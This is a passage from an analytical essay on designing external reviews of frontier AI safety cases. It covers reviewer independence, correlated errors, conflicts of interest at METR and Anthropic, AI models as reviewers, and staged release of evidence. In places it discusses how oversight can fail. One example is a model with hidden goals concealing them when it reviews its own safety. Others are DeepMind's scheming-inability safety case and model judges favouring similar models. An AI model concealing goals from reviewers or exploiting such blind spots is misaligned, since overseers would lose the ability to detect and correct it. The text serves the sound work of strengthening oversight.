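The developer chose the 50 claims on the list and may have left out an assumption because it seemed too obvious to write down. A random draw from the list will never pick that assumption, so reviewers need the right to add claims. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors set their own criteria instead of checking only the approaches a company has already selected, and that they be able to adjust the scope as issues emerge. A commissioner can allow for this by leaving some of the 80 days unassigned, so that a reviewer who discovers an unstated assumption in the third week has time to examine it.

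A commissioner faces similar choices when a developer writes more safety cases than outsiders can review. Like the second readers in the Canadian scheme, an outside reviewer who receives only the cases that worried the internal assessor would never see a case in which the assessor had overlooked something. If a developer writes 20 cases a year and the budget covers five, the commissioner might choose three and draw the other two at random from the remaining 17, after the developer has finished all 20 and before it acts on any of them. When the cases arrive one by one through the year, the commissioner can hold a separate draw for each, with odds fixed in advance.

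## Choosing reviewers whose mistakes differ

The ideal reviewer for the claims that need close examination would catch a large share of the faults the developer missed. A commissioner can't require this in a contract, because nobody knows in advance what those faults are. Contracts usually require an "independent" reviewer instead. "Independent" can mean at least four things, and most conflict-of-interest rules cover only two of them.

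### Four kinds of independence

Reviewers are financially and professionally independent if their income and next job don't depend on what the developer thinks of the review. They are socially independent if they are not judging the work of friends, partners or former colleagues. They have independence of evidence if they can gather their own, for example by running new tests, instead of relying on what the developer supplies. The least familiar kind is independence of method, which two reviewers lack if they learned the same techniques, worry about the same failures and would run the same tests, even if they have never met.

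Money and social ties mostly affect whether reviewers report a fault they have noticed, while the evidence they examine and the methods they use affect whether they notice it. A reviewer with no financial or personal connection to the developer can therefore miss everything the developer missed if both rely on the same evidence and methods.

A reviewer can work without payment and still depend on the developer for evidence. METR was not paid for its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, which it summarised on 1 September (METR, 2026), but its evidence came mainly from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of the company's AI R&D Intel team. METR added what it knew about earlier models and a small number of its own tests, for which it had ten business days of access. If Anthropic had made a mistake in running its benchmarks, METR's own tests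 were the part of the evaluation most likely to reveal it.

The February risk report posed the same difficulty. Its section on automated R&D relied heavily on Anthropic's internal tests, monitoring and staff survey. METR had seen some of this material through other projects, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

A made-up example shows how much shared evidence can matter. Suppose a test fails to reveal a dangerous ability in 20% of the models that have it, and an expert reading the results overlooks a visible warning 10% of the time. One expert will miss 28% of the dangerous models. Adding a second expert who has no ties to the developer or contact with the first, but reads the same results, reduces this to about 21%. Ten more such experts could not bring the miss rate below 20%, because none of them can see what the test missed. If the second expert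 instead ran a different test with the same error rates, and its misses were unrelated to the first test's, the two experts would both miss only about 8%.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers once hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately. If each team made different mistakes, the system could use the answer that most of the programs gave, which would nearly always be right. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

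Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and did not collaborate. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 test cases, then ran all 27 on a million more inputs.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities failed together too. In *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson found that some students had made the same logical error, while others had made different errors that happened to cause failures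 on the same awkward inputs.

These students had no shared employer to please and had not copied each other. Eckhardt and Lee had already published an explanation, that some inputs are hard for everyone, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985).

Their reasoning also works for reviewers and faults. Let m(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer misses a particular fault x. Two reviewers who work separately both miss that fault with probability m(x)². Averaging over all faults (E means the average, and Var the variance, which measures how much m differs from fault to fault) gives:

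P(both miss) = E[m²] = (E[m])² + Var(m)

The first term is the product of the two miss rates. The variance is positive unless every fault is equally hard to find. Two reviewers of the same kind will therefore both miss a fault more often than that product suggests, even if they never speak to each other.

Littlewood and Miller extended this to two different kinds of programmer in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989). If m₁(x) is the chance that the developer's assessor misses a fault and m₂(x) is the chance that the outside reviewer does, then:

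P(both miss) = E[m₁] × E[m₂] + Cov(m₁, m₂)

The last term, the covariance, measures whether the same faults are hard for both reviewers. It is positive if they are, zero if the difficulties are unrelated, and negative if the faults one reviewer tends to miss are easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair does better than two independent reviewers would.

Suppose half the faults in a safety case concern how the developer ran its tests, and half concern how people will use the model. The developer's assessor, a testing expert, misses 10% of the first kind and 70% of the second, or 40% overall. The commissioner can choose among three outsiders who also miss 40% overall:

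| Outside reviewer | Testing faults missed | Usage faults missed | Faults that both miss | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another testing expert | 10% | 70% | 25% | +9 points |
| A generalist | 40% | 40% | 16% | 0 |
| An expert on usage | 70% | 10% | 7% | −9 points |

The assessor, the testing expert and the usage expert have the same overall sensitivity. But of every 40 faults the assessor misses, the testing expert would find 15 and the usage expert 33. A developer whose staff are all testing experts might still think the usage expert is the weaker candidate, because the staff would notice every testing fault the usage expert overlooked.

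In English breast screening, two readers would have found 94% of cancers if their misses had been unrelated. The programme found 81%, so the covariance was about 13 percentage points.

Nobody can yet measure m₁ and m₂ for AI reviewers, so whoever commissions a review has to guess their covariance from the reviewers' backgrounds and methods. In one encouraging example, the outside team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case undermined the case's premise about stealth by citing a faulty security update and a trading firm's bad code, neither of which involved testing AI models.

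### When pooling judgements helps

Medical researchers have studied the related problem of combining several doctors' opinions into one decision. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, pooled radiologists' separate readings of the same mammograms using simple voting rules. The groups recalled more women with cancer and fewer women without it than single radiologists did, and they also did better than the best radiologist in the group.

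In *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016) simulated groups of doctors using more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer that over 140 doctors had made. Groups did better than their best member when the doctors were about equally accurate, but not when their accuracy differed too much.

If three doctors are each right 75% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. But if one is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the vote is right only 79% of the time, so the patient would do better with the best doctor alone. The two weaker doctors sometimes correct the best one, but more often they outvote a correct diagnosis.

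A commissioner who plans to count votes or average risk estimates should therefore choose reviewers of similar ability. But if somebody will investigate each objection on its merits, a real flaw can count even when only one reviewer finds it. In that kind of safety case review, a less accurate reviewer with unusual expertise may add more than a second excellent reviewer with the usual expertise. The less accurate reviewer will also raise more false alarms, which somebody has to spend time checking.

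Frequent disagreement with others is not enough reason on its own to choose a reviewer. In a later paper, *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (2019), Kurvers and colleagues found that doctors whose decisions resembled their colleagues' tended to be more accurate. A frequent dissenter may have a different perspective or may just have poor judgement. Past objections that turned out to be correct are much better evidence than a high rate of dissent.

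### A junior reader after a senior one

Seniority can also make reviewers less independent. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* covers 83,265 mammograms from north-east Scotland, read by 11 readers in 81 pairings, with Reader A followed by Reader B counted separately from B followed by A. Second readers were initially blinded but could choose to see the first reader's opinion and name.

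The study measured agreement in each pairing with Cohen's kappa, which averaged 0.58 and ranged from 0.21 to 0.96. Agreement tended to be higher when the first reader was the more experienced of the two. The correlation between kappa and the experience gap (the second reader's years minus the first's) was r = −0.395, so the gap accounted for about a sixth of the variation among pairings (r² = 0.16).

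Four of the 11 readers also agreed with the same colleagues significantly more or less often depending on who read first. Two people judging independently should agree about as often in either order, so some second readers were probably deferring to the first. But the records don't show who looked at the first opinion, and just knowing that someone else had already read the images might change how a reader behaves.

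The study found no significant link between agreement and the cancer detection rate, but it was unlikely to detect a modest effect. It included 712 cancers, or about nine per pairing, and one pairing had read only 118 mammograms. It also left out interval cancers, so if a senior reader missed a tumour and a junior one deferred, neither would have recalled the woman, and her cancer would not have appeared in the data.

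A junior outside team reviewing a famous AI laboratory's safety case probably feels a stronger pull to defer than the Scottish readers did. Those readers could choose not to look at a colleague's name, but the team always knows which company wrote the safety case. Its members may have learned their methods from papers by the people who wrote it, and may hope to work with them one day. A commissioner should therefore give such a team's agreement less weight. Its objections may deserve more weight than usual, because people inclined to defer are likely to object only when they feel sure.

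The Scottish study suggests letting newly qualified readers work unblinded so that they can learn from senior colleagues. That is sensible training, and junior AI researchers could shadow reviews in the same way. However, a commissioner should not count a trainee's agreement as a second opinion.

Hiring somebody senior creates a different problem. Most people with long experience of frontier models got it by working at or closely with a frontier company, so they have social ties to the industry and are used to its methods. One way to reduce this problem is to add someone senior in another field, such as computer security, statistics or nuclear safety. That person would have enough standing to contradict a famous laboratory and would be less likely to share its habits. They would need a colleague who understands the models, because a reviewer who can't follow the evidence won't find many problems.

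### The dispute over METR

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed outside evaluators such as METR in the company. He cited the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks as a precedent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concluded that it is not.

Gyges first cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the same standard. Gyges also objects that METR has only about 35 employees, that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, and that METR accepts free tokens, worth a lot of money, for using the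 companies' models.

Another objection concerns indirect funding. According to Gyges, the main funders of the charity Coefficient Giving are investors in Anthropic, and the charity paid for a RAND programme that gave METR ten million dollars. Gyges suspects the money was always likely to reach METR but admits there is no proof.

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its money comes from foundations, individuals and pooled funds, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It acknowledges receiving "significant free tokens", which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

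In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a broader complaint about the network METR belongs to, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities help create evaluators, and staff move among all three. The test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies that test to the whole network, and asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had a name like "Cleaner Futures".

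Gyges is probably right that METR would fail an accountant's test of social independence, but METR has a financial independence that accountants lack, since the companies they audit pay them. The objections about staff and authority are also fair, though they would apply equally to a small evaluator whose staff had never met anyone from Anthropic. They are reasons to limit what reviewers can claim to have covered and to give someone else the power to block a release.

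In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's reasoning, which is some evidence that its friendships don't keep it quiet. Its record is much weaker evidence on whether METR and Anthropic share blind spots. People who eat lunch together and read the same papers may worry about the same dangers, and an objection that occurs to nobody at either organisation will not appear in a review by either.

Anthropic's criteria for evaluators put expertise first. Anthropic also rules out shareholders and says evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they review. Operational independence is hard for any embedded evaluator to achieve. METR's team at Anthropic uses the company's computers, desks and data, so Anthropic could stop its work in an afternoon. Deep access increases this sort of dependence, but it also makes the evaluator's evidence more independent, and that is usually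 a good trade for checking whether a developer's test results are right.

A commissioner who uses METR could reduce the remaining overlap by choosing the second organisation from outside METR's circle. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on companies to embed several organisations with different viewpoints and expertise. It also calls for evaluators to be free to say publicly where their conclusions differ. This is good advice, but two organisations may provide less variety than expected if they share funders, training and former colleagues.

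### Conflict rules and who pays

Disclosure forms can miss obvious conflicts. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Its checklist covers whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, but not jobs they have just left or might soon take. For METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the answer on the form was "No", although one evaluator had been in talks with the company about a job. METR disclosed the talks separately, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have disclosed only what the form required. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

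AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership stake in them but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, though nothing public suggests that it controls the company.

A rival's influence on a reviewer is less worrying in one respect than the developer's. A reviewer who wants to embarrass the developer will raise too many objections, which others can check, but one who wants to please the developer will leave out some faults, giving others nothing to check. American heart associations let an expert with a tie to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects, and the same rule could work for reviewers with ties to a rival developer.

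Brundage and colleagues, including staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. A cooling-off period gives reviewers less reason to be lenient in the hope of a job. It does much less to ensure that they think differently from the company, because someone who left a laboratory two years ago probably still thinks the way its staff do. Former employees can also be unusually good reviewers, since they know which shortcuts the company tends to take. With so few experts available, a long cooling-off period might do more harm than good. A shorter one, combined with full disclosure and a colleague from a different background, seems better.

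Evaluators disagree about payment. METR refuses money from AI companies, while Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation, as they do in larger, established industries. An unpaid reviewer relies on donors for funding and on the developer's goodwill for access. A paid reviewer needs the same goodwill and also has an incentive to keep the developer as a client.

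Anthropic is now paying one of its evaluators, Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to do so using Claude. The AI Evaluator Forum says embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess, a condition Accenture would have trouble meeting.

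The letter also rules out payment that depends on an evaluator's findings. A flat fee formally meets this condition, but the developer may still read the findings before deciding whether to hire the evaluator again. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

Pollution auditing provides good evidence that such changes can work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India. The factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid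 them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Pollution is also easier to measure twice than the risk from an AI model. Still, a commissioner could copy most of the design. Several developers could pay into a fund, and the fund could choose each reviewer from an approved list and guarantee the fee before the work began. This would make reviewers more willing to report the problems they find, but they would still need different evidence and methods to find more of them.

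### AI models as reviewers

An AI model can read a whole safety case in minutes, and the prospect of a job at the company can't bias its review. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a section in which Claude reviews the assessment. But Claude is far from an outside reviewer, because Anthropic trained it and supplied its evidence, and the report is about the safety of Claude models. If a model had hidden goals, a review of its own safety would be an obvious place to conceal them.

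Claude's objections can still be useful because people can check them without trusting Claude, but its approval should count for very little. Publishing Claude's review along with the report is good practice as long as nobody counts it as the second reading.

AI models also seem to be poor at some of the judgements reviewers have to make. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would do at least as well as that model about 4% of the time, and since it was the best of several, luck could explain much of its lead over chance. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two scored near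 chance and one below it.

Choosing between research proposals differs from finding a fault in an argument, and the experts' labels are opinions. But both tasks require a sense of which considerations matter most. Models have become far better at mathematics and programming over the same period, so a commissioner should not assume that a model with excellent benchmark scores is good at judging a safety case.

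Using several models may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

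Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Both papers tested models that are now well out of date, and newer ones may behave differently. If the trend has continued, a panel of the strongest models would be the most tempting choice but among the least varied.

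AI can also make human reviewers more alike. METR uses the free tokens it receives partly for evaluations, and Anthropic's staff use Claude throughout their work. If the developer's assessor and the outside reviewer each ask the same model how a safety argument might fail, both will start from nearly the same list, with the same omissions. Reviewers can avoid some of this overlap by writing their own list before consulting a model, and by recording which models they used and for what.

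Models are better suited to work that a person can verify quickly. A model could recalculate every figure in a safety case, check whether each source supports the claim that cites it, and list the differences between two drafts. In a case with hundreds of citations, a first pass by a model would leave the reviewers more time to look for problems that both the developer and the model would miss.

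## Deciding what the reviewer sees first

Reviewers with unusual methods can still repeat the developer's view if they read it before forming their own. Screening programmes can guard against this by hiding the first reader's decision from the second. Researchers in the Netherlands and England have measured the effect, and their results seem to conflict. Blinded reading caught more cancers than unblinded reading in the Netherlands, while in England it caught about the same number but caused fewer false alarms.

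### Two countries, two results

The Dutch study covered 87,487 screens in the south of the country between July 2009 and July 2011. Radiologists alternated monthly between blinded and unblinded reading, and the programme recalled every woman they disagreed about. Cooper and colleagues, whose data came from English centres that used arbitration, found no other study that directly compared the two ways of reading in a screening programme.

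| | Dutch, blinded | Dutch, unblinded | English, blinded | English, unblinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens | 44,491 | 42,996 | 382,490 | 736,701 |
| Women recalled | 3.3% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screens | 7.4 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 76% | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 22% | 23% | 22.1% | 20.6% |

The Dutch researchers followed women for two years and the English researchers for three, so the sensitivity figures are comparable only within each country. The English researchers also counted a cancer as found if the programme recalled the woman but doctors diagnosed the cancer only later.

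For every 1,000 Dutch women, blinding led to 0.9 more cancers found at screening, 0.6 fewer interval cancers and 4.4 more recalls. So about one in five of the extra recalls found a cancer, much the same as for the programme's other recalls. In England, the programme recalled 452 women for every 100 cancers it found when it used blinding, and 486 when it did not.

Part of the conflict comes from the rule for settling disagreements. The Dutch team had third readers decide the disputed cases retrospectively, to estimate what arbitration would have done. Cooper and colleagues report that, with arbitration, the advantage of blinding in sensitivity shrank from 7.6 percentage points to 3.3, and its positive predictive value became higher (31.2% against 27.5%). These results look much more like the English ones, although nobody tested whether the remaining differences could be due to chance.

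But the rule cannot explain everything. When either reader can trigger a recall, a woman recalled by the first reader goes to hospital whatever the second reader decides. A Dutch second reader could therefore change the outcome only by recalling a woman whom the first reader had passed. So if seeing the first decision made second readers miss cancers, it must have made them too ready to accept a pass. The English data show no sign of this.

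### English readers copied recalls but not passes

Cooper and colleagues modelled how second readers responded to each kind of first decision. At a woman's first screen, the second reader had a 74.7% chance of agreeing with a recall if they could see the first decision and a 69.8% chance if they could not. After a pass, the chance of the second reader wanting a recall was 2.32% if they could see the decision and 2.33% if they could not.

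By these figures, blinded readers disagreed with about 30% of recalls and unblinded readers with about 25%, so disagreement was roughly a sixth less common when readers could see the recall. In England a disagreement goes to arbitration, while a woman recalled by both readers usually goes straight to a clinic. If the unblinded readers had disagreed with recalls as often as the blinded ones, arbitrators would have considered about 2,200 more cases.

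Seeing that the first reader had passed a case did not appear to make second readers miss more cancers. In the unblinded group, first readers missed 2,020 cancers and the second reading found 584 of them (29%). In the blinded group, it found 289 of 1,057 (27%). These counts are unadjusted, and the small difference could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about five percentage points lower with blinding to about two points higher.

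However, the English centres chose for themselves whether to blind. Fourteen did, 23 did not and six did some of each. First readers had no earlier opinion to copy, yet they recalled 5.09% of women in the blinded group and 5.35% in the unblinded group, a gap of 0.26 percentage points. The gap for second readers was 0.45 points, so more than half of it might come from differences between centres. The six mixed centres showed a similar drop in recalls with blinding, which is some reassurance about the second-reader result.

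Differences between centres could also have hidden a real effect on missed cancers. If the centres that left decisions visible had better second readers, those readers might have found enough extra cancers to make up for the ones they overlooked out of deference. "Unblinded" also meant only that the software would show the first reader's decision. Nobody recorded whether second readers looked at it before making up their minds.

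The Dutch design deals with these problems better, because the same region alternated between blinded and unblinded reading. But its result depends on fairly few cancers. Unblinded reading would have had to find about 28 more of the roughly 370 cancers in its group to match the sensitivity of blinded reading.

Readers who disagreed with a colleague may also have faced different pressures in the two programmes. A Dutch reader who overruled a colleague's pass sent the woman to hospital with no further check, whereas an English reader sent the case to arbitrators. Knowing about the pass may therefore have made Dutch readers more hesitant to disagree. This is a guess, but if it is right, blinding matters most for a reviewer whose objection can delay a model without anyone else's agreement.

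### How a wrong all-clear can hide a fault

A safety case always comes with a favourable first opinion, so how reviewers respond to an all-clear matters most for AI. The English result is encouraging, but a pass in screening gives the second reader very little reason to agree, because about 95% of first readings are passes and they come without an argument. A safety case contains pages of reasons, written by people who know the system better than the reviewer does.

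A randomised trial with skin biopsies shows that seeing one other diagnosis can be enough to influence an expert's own. In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), 149 specialists each diagnosed 18 biopsies of moles and melanomas, then diagnosed the same 18 again at least a year later. The second time, the researchers showed them another specialist's diagnosis for some of the biopsies, always either more severe or less severe than their own first diagnosis.

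Specialists were 52% more likely to make their diagnosis more severe when they saw a more severe one than when they saw none. Seeing a milder diagnosis made them 38% more likely to make theirs milder. Some moved away from diagnoses that had been correct. Differences between hospitals cannot explain this, because the researchers decided at random which diagnoses each specialist saw. The trial exaggerates how often the problem would arise in practice, since every diagnosis the specialists saw contradicted their own earlier one.

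According to The Medical Republic's *Should doctors be blinded to first opinions?*, nearly a third of the specialists had said beforehand that other people's diagnoses did not influence them at all, but they were swayed about as much as the rest. A commissioner therefore learns little by asking reviewers whether they can keep an open mind. Joann Elmore, who led the trial, also said that doctors who knew the first diagnosis wanted to support the colleague who had made it.

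Experiments with AI advice have produced even larger effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to put mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

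These drops overstate the harm because they are measured against correct advice, not against no advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) also cautions that the researchers simulated the AI system, so the results show how people respond to supposed AI advice and may not predict what happens with a real product.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared readers with and without a real AI system. Ten English screening readers read 60 mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with the AI's marks. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and their eyes stopped on the images slightly less often. When the AI wrongly marked healthy women, the readers did not follow it, and they passed 39% of those women, up from 21% unaided.

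So a colleague's recalls swayed English second readers, but passes did not. The opposite happened with AI, whose all-clears swayed readers while its false alarms did not. Perhaps the readers with AI expected a good system to mark any cancer, so an unmarked mammogram seemed reassuring. A colleague's pass in ordinary screening is much less informative because nearly every woman gets one. A safety case seems closer to the AI experiment, since the reviewer knows that the developer had every opportunity to look for the danger.

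But the study had only ten readers and 14 cancers, a small basis for any conclusion. Everyone read without AI first, so the order may have affected the results, and the researchers had filled the set with AI mistakes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* calls the study a pilot and reports that the researchers urged caution.

The invented reviewer added 12 percentage points to an internal assessor's 60%. If reading the developer's view first reduced that reviewer's finds by the same proportion as the lack of an AI flag reduced those ten readers' finds, the review would add less than seven points. If the reviewer behaved like the English second readers, the review would still add 12.

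### Hide the verdict first

Some reviewers might compromise by reading the developer's overall conclusion first and its detailed reasoning later. Gommers (2026) tested something similar in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*. Nine Dutch screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, under three conditions: with no AI help, with the AI's overall verdict and all its marks shown immediately, and with the verdict shown immediately and the option to click to reveal the marks.

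Gommers measured accuracy as the chance that a radiologist would give a random cancer a higher suspicion score than a random healthy case, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The results depended heavily on whether the AI was right:

| | No AI | Verdict first, marks on request | Verdict and marks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right (102 mammograms) | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| AI was wrong (48 mammograms) | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

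Holding back the marks gave no measurable protection when the AI was wrong. Gommers did not test hiding the verdict as well, so the experiment can't show whether that would have worked. But it suggests that a reviewer who has read "the risk is very low" may already be anchored, even before seeing the other 200 pages.

When the AI was right, seeing its opinion made the radiologists considerably more accurate (top row), which is a reason not to hide the first opinion permanently. Developers are often right too, and they know things about their systems that a reviewer would never guess. A reviewer needs that knowledge eventually, but can form their own view first.

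In Dutch breast screening, the technologists who take the mammograms also look for abnormalities and can send the radiologist a warning. Geertse, Setz-Pels and colleagues (*Added Value of Prereading Screening Mammograms for Breast Cancer by Radiologic Technologists*, 2022) hid these warnings from radiologists in alternate months. Radiologists recalled 2.1% of 53,291 women when they could not see the warnings and 2.4% of 56,305 when they could. They found cancer at nearly the same rate (6.5 and 6.4 per 1,000 women), so a larger share of the recalled women had cancer when the warnings were hidden (30.6% against 26.2%).

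The hidden warnings were still used, because every six weeks the programme reviewed all the cases in which technologist and radiologist had disagreed, and it could still recall the woman. The study therefore compared early warnings with late ones, and the late ones caused fewer false alarms with no apparent drop in the number of cancers detected.

Lorenz (2021) reports in *Prereading of Screening Mammograms by Technologists May Not Improve Interpretation* that the programme has since changed its routine. Radiologists now read the images first, see any warning immediately afterwards, and may then change their decision. Geertse told Lorenz that only further research could show whether this worked better. Gommers describes a similar rule in the Danish capital region, where radiologists should consider the AI's marks only after judging the mammogram themselves.

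### What forensic laboratories do

Forensic scientists have a version of this routine for evidence that is open to interpretation. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) reports that official investigators blamed the error partly on circular reasoning. An examiner who has studied a suspect's clear print may start to see its features in the unclear print from the crime scene.

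In the 2015 letter *Context Management Toolbox*, Dror and several co-authors proposed a method called linear sequential unmasking. Examiners first analyse the crime-scene print alone and state how confident they are. They see the suspect's print only after that, and the method limits how far they may change their first analysis. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* (2022) adds that examiners should document any changes so that others can see them.

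Later versions cover all the information in a case. Examiners start with the information that is least likely to bias them, most objective and most relevant. In an example from *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024), a handwriting expert studies the disputed document before the suspect's handwriting. Laboratories had little practical guidance on doing this, and CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) offers a worksheet.

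This suits safety cases better than the blinding used in screening. A second radiologist doesn't need the first one's opinion, because the mammogram contains all the information they need. A safety case is itself an argument, so the reviewer has to read it, but the commissioner can control when they do.

### Releasing a safety case in three stages

A commissioner could release the material in this order:

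| Stage | What the reviewer receives | What the reviewer records before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | System description, raw evidence and the exact claim | Ways the model could cause harm, the claim's weakest points, a provisional rating |
| Argument | The developer's reasoning and sources | Gaps in the argument, each change of mind and the reason for it |
| Opinions | The developer's own risk rating, its list of known weaknesses and its internal review | A final rating, each change of mind and the reason for it |

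The system description should explain which tools and data the model can reach, who uses it and who checks its work. Raw evidence includes test transcripts, scores from every run and incident logs, but not the developer's summary of them. The reviewer can also apply the forensic rule here by reading logs and transcripts before staff surveys or interviews, which contain people's opinions.

The reviewer will know that the developer thinks the model is safe, because that is what a safety case argues. But at first they need not know how confident the developer is, why, or which weaknesses it has already noticed. The evidence package should leave out executive summaries, risk ratings and conclusions. If the reviewer asks an AI model to summarise the safety case, they should also wait until the last stage to read that summary, because it would give them an opinion before they have formed their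 own.

Most of what the reviewer records in the evidence stage comes from recommendations in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to work out for themselves how the system could cause harm and compare the result with the developer's analysis. They also recommend that reviewers judge the weakest points and the remaining risk before reading the developer's view of either. When there are several reviewers, each should do this alone before the group meets.

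Reviewers could borrow the rating scale that the same team used for evidence: strong, moderate or weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. The team avoided numerical scores because the pieces of evidence overlapped and any probabilities would have been highly subjective. Reviewers should also note how confident they are in each rating, as forensic examiners do.

The reviewer sends this record to the commissioner, who then releases the argument. After that the reviewer may revise any part of the record, but the original version stays on file. Forensic laboratories limit such changes, which makes sense for a fingerprint. But a safety reviewer will often have misunderstood something about an unfamiliar system, and preventing corrections would make reviews worse.

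Each entry in the log should state whether the developer showed the reviewer something new or the reviewer simply decided to trust the developer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) found a similar split among trainee radiologists who saw an AI's output after reading mammograms themselves. They sometimes changed a category because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, but when only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves. If the log showed that a reviewer had withdrawn ten concerns on trust, the commissioner would have good reason to ask for another opinion.

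Nobody seems to have published a trial of blinded safety case review, with these stages or in any other form. In April 2026, the closest work Barrett and colleagues knew of to their own was METR's reviews of Anthropic, in which METR had the company's conclusions from the start. The case for staged release therefore rests on medicine and forensic science, where the evidence is mixed on how much seeing a favourable opinion causes reviewers to miss.

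Barrett and colleagues did not blind their own review either, and they still found a serious weakness. They were trying to show that the system was unsafe, which probably helped. So staged release isn't the only defence against anchoring.

Their experience does support keeping a record of first impressions. Each of them had written down their initial doubts, and when they went back to the list at the end of the project, they found that several significant points had dropped out of the analysis. For example, they had noticed at the start that the safety case treated scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, when a model might be partly able to do it. Without the list, they might not have realised that they had never followed this up.

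### One claim, stage by stage

Suppose a reviewer had received Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in this way. The reviewer and their decisions are imaginary, but the claim and the evidence are real.

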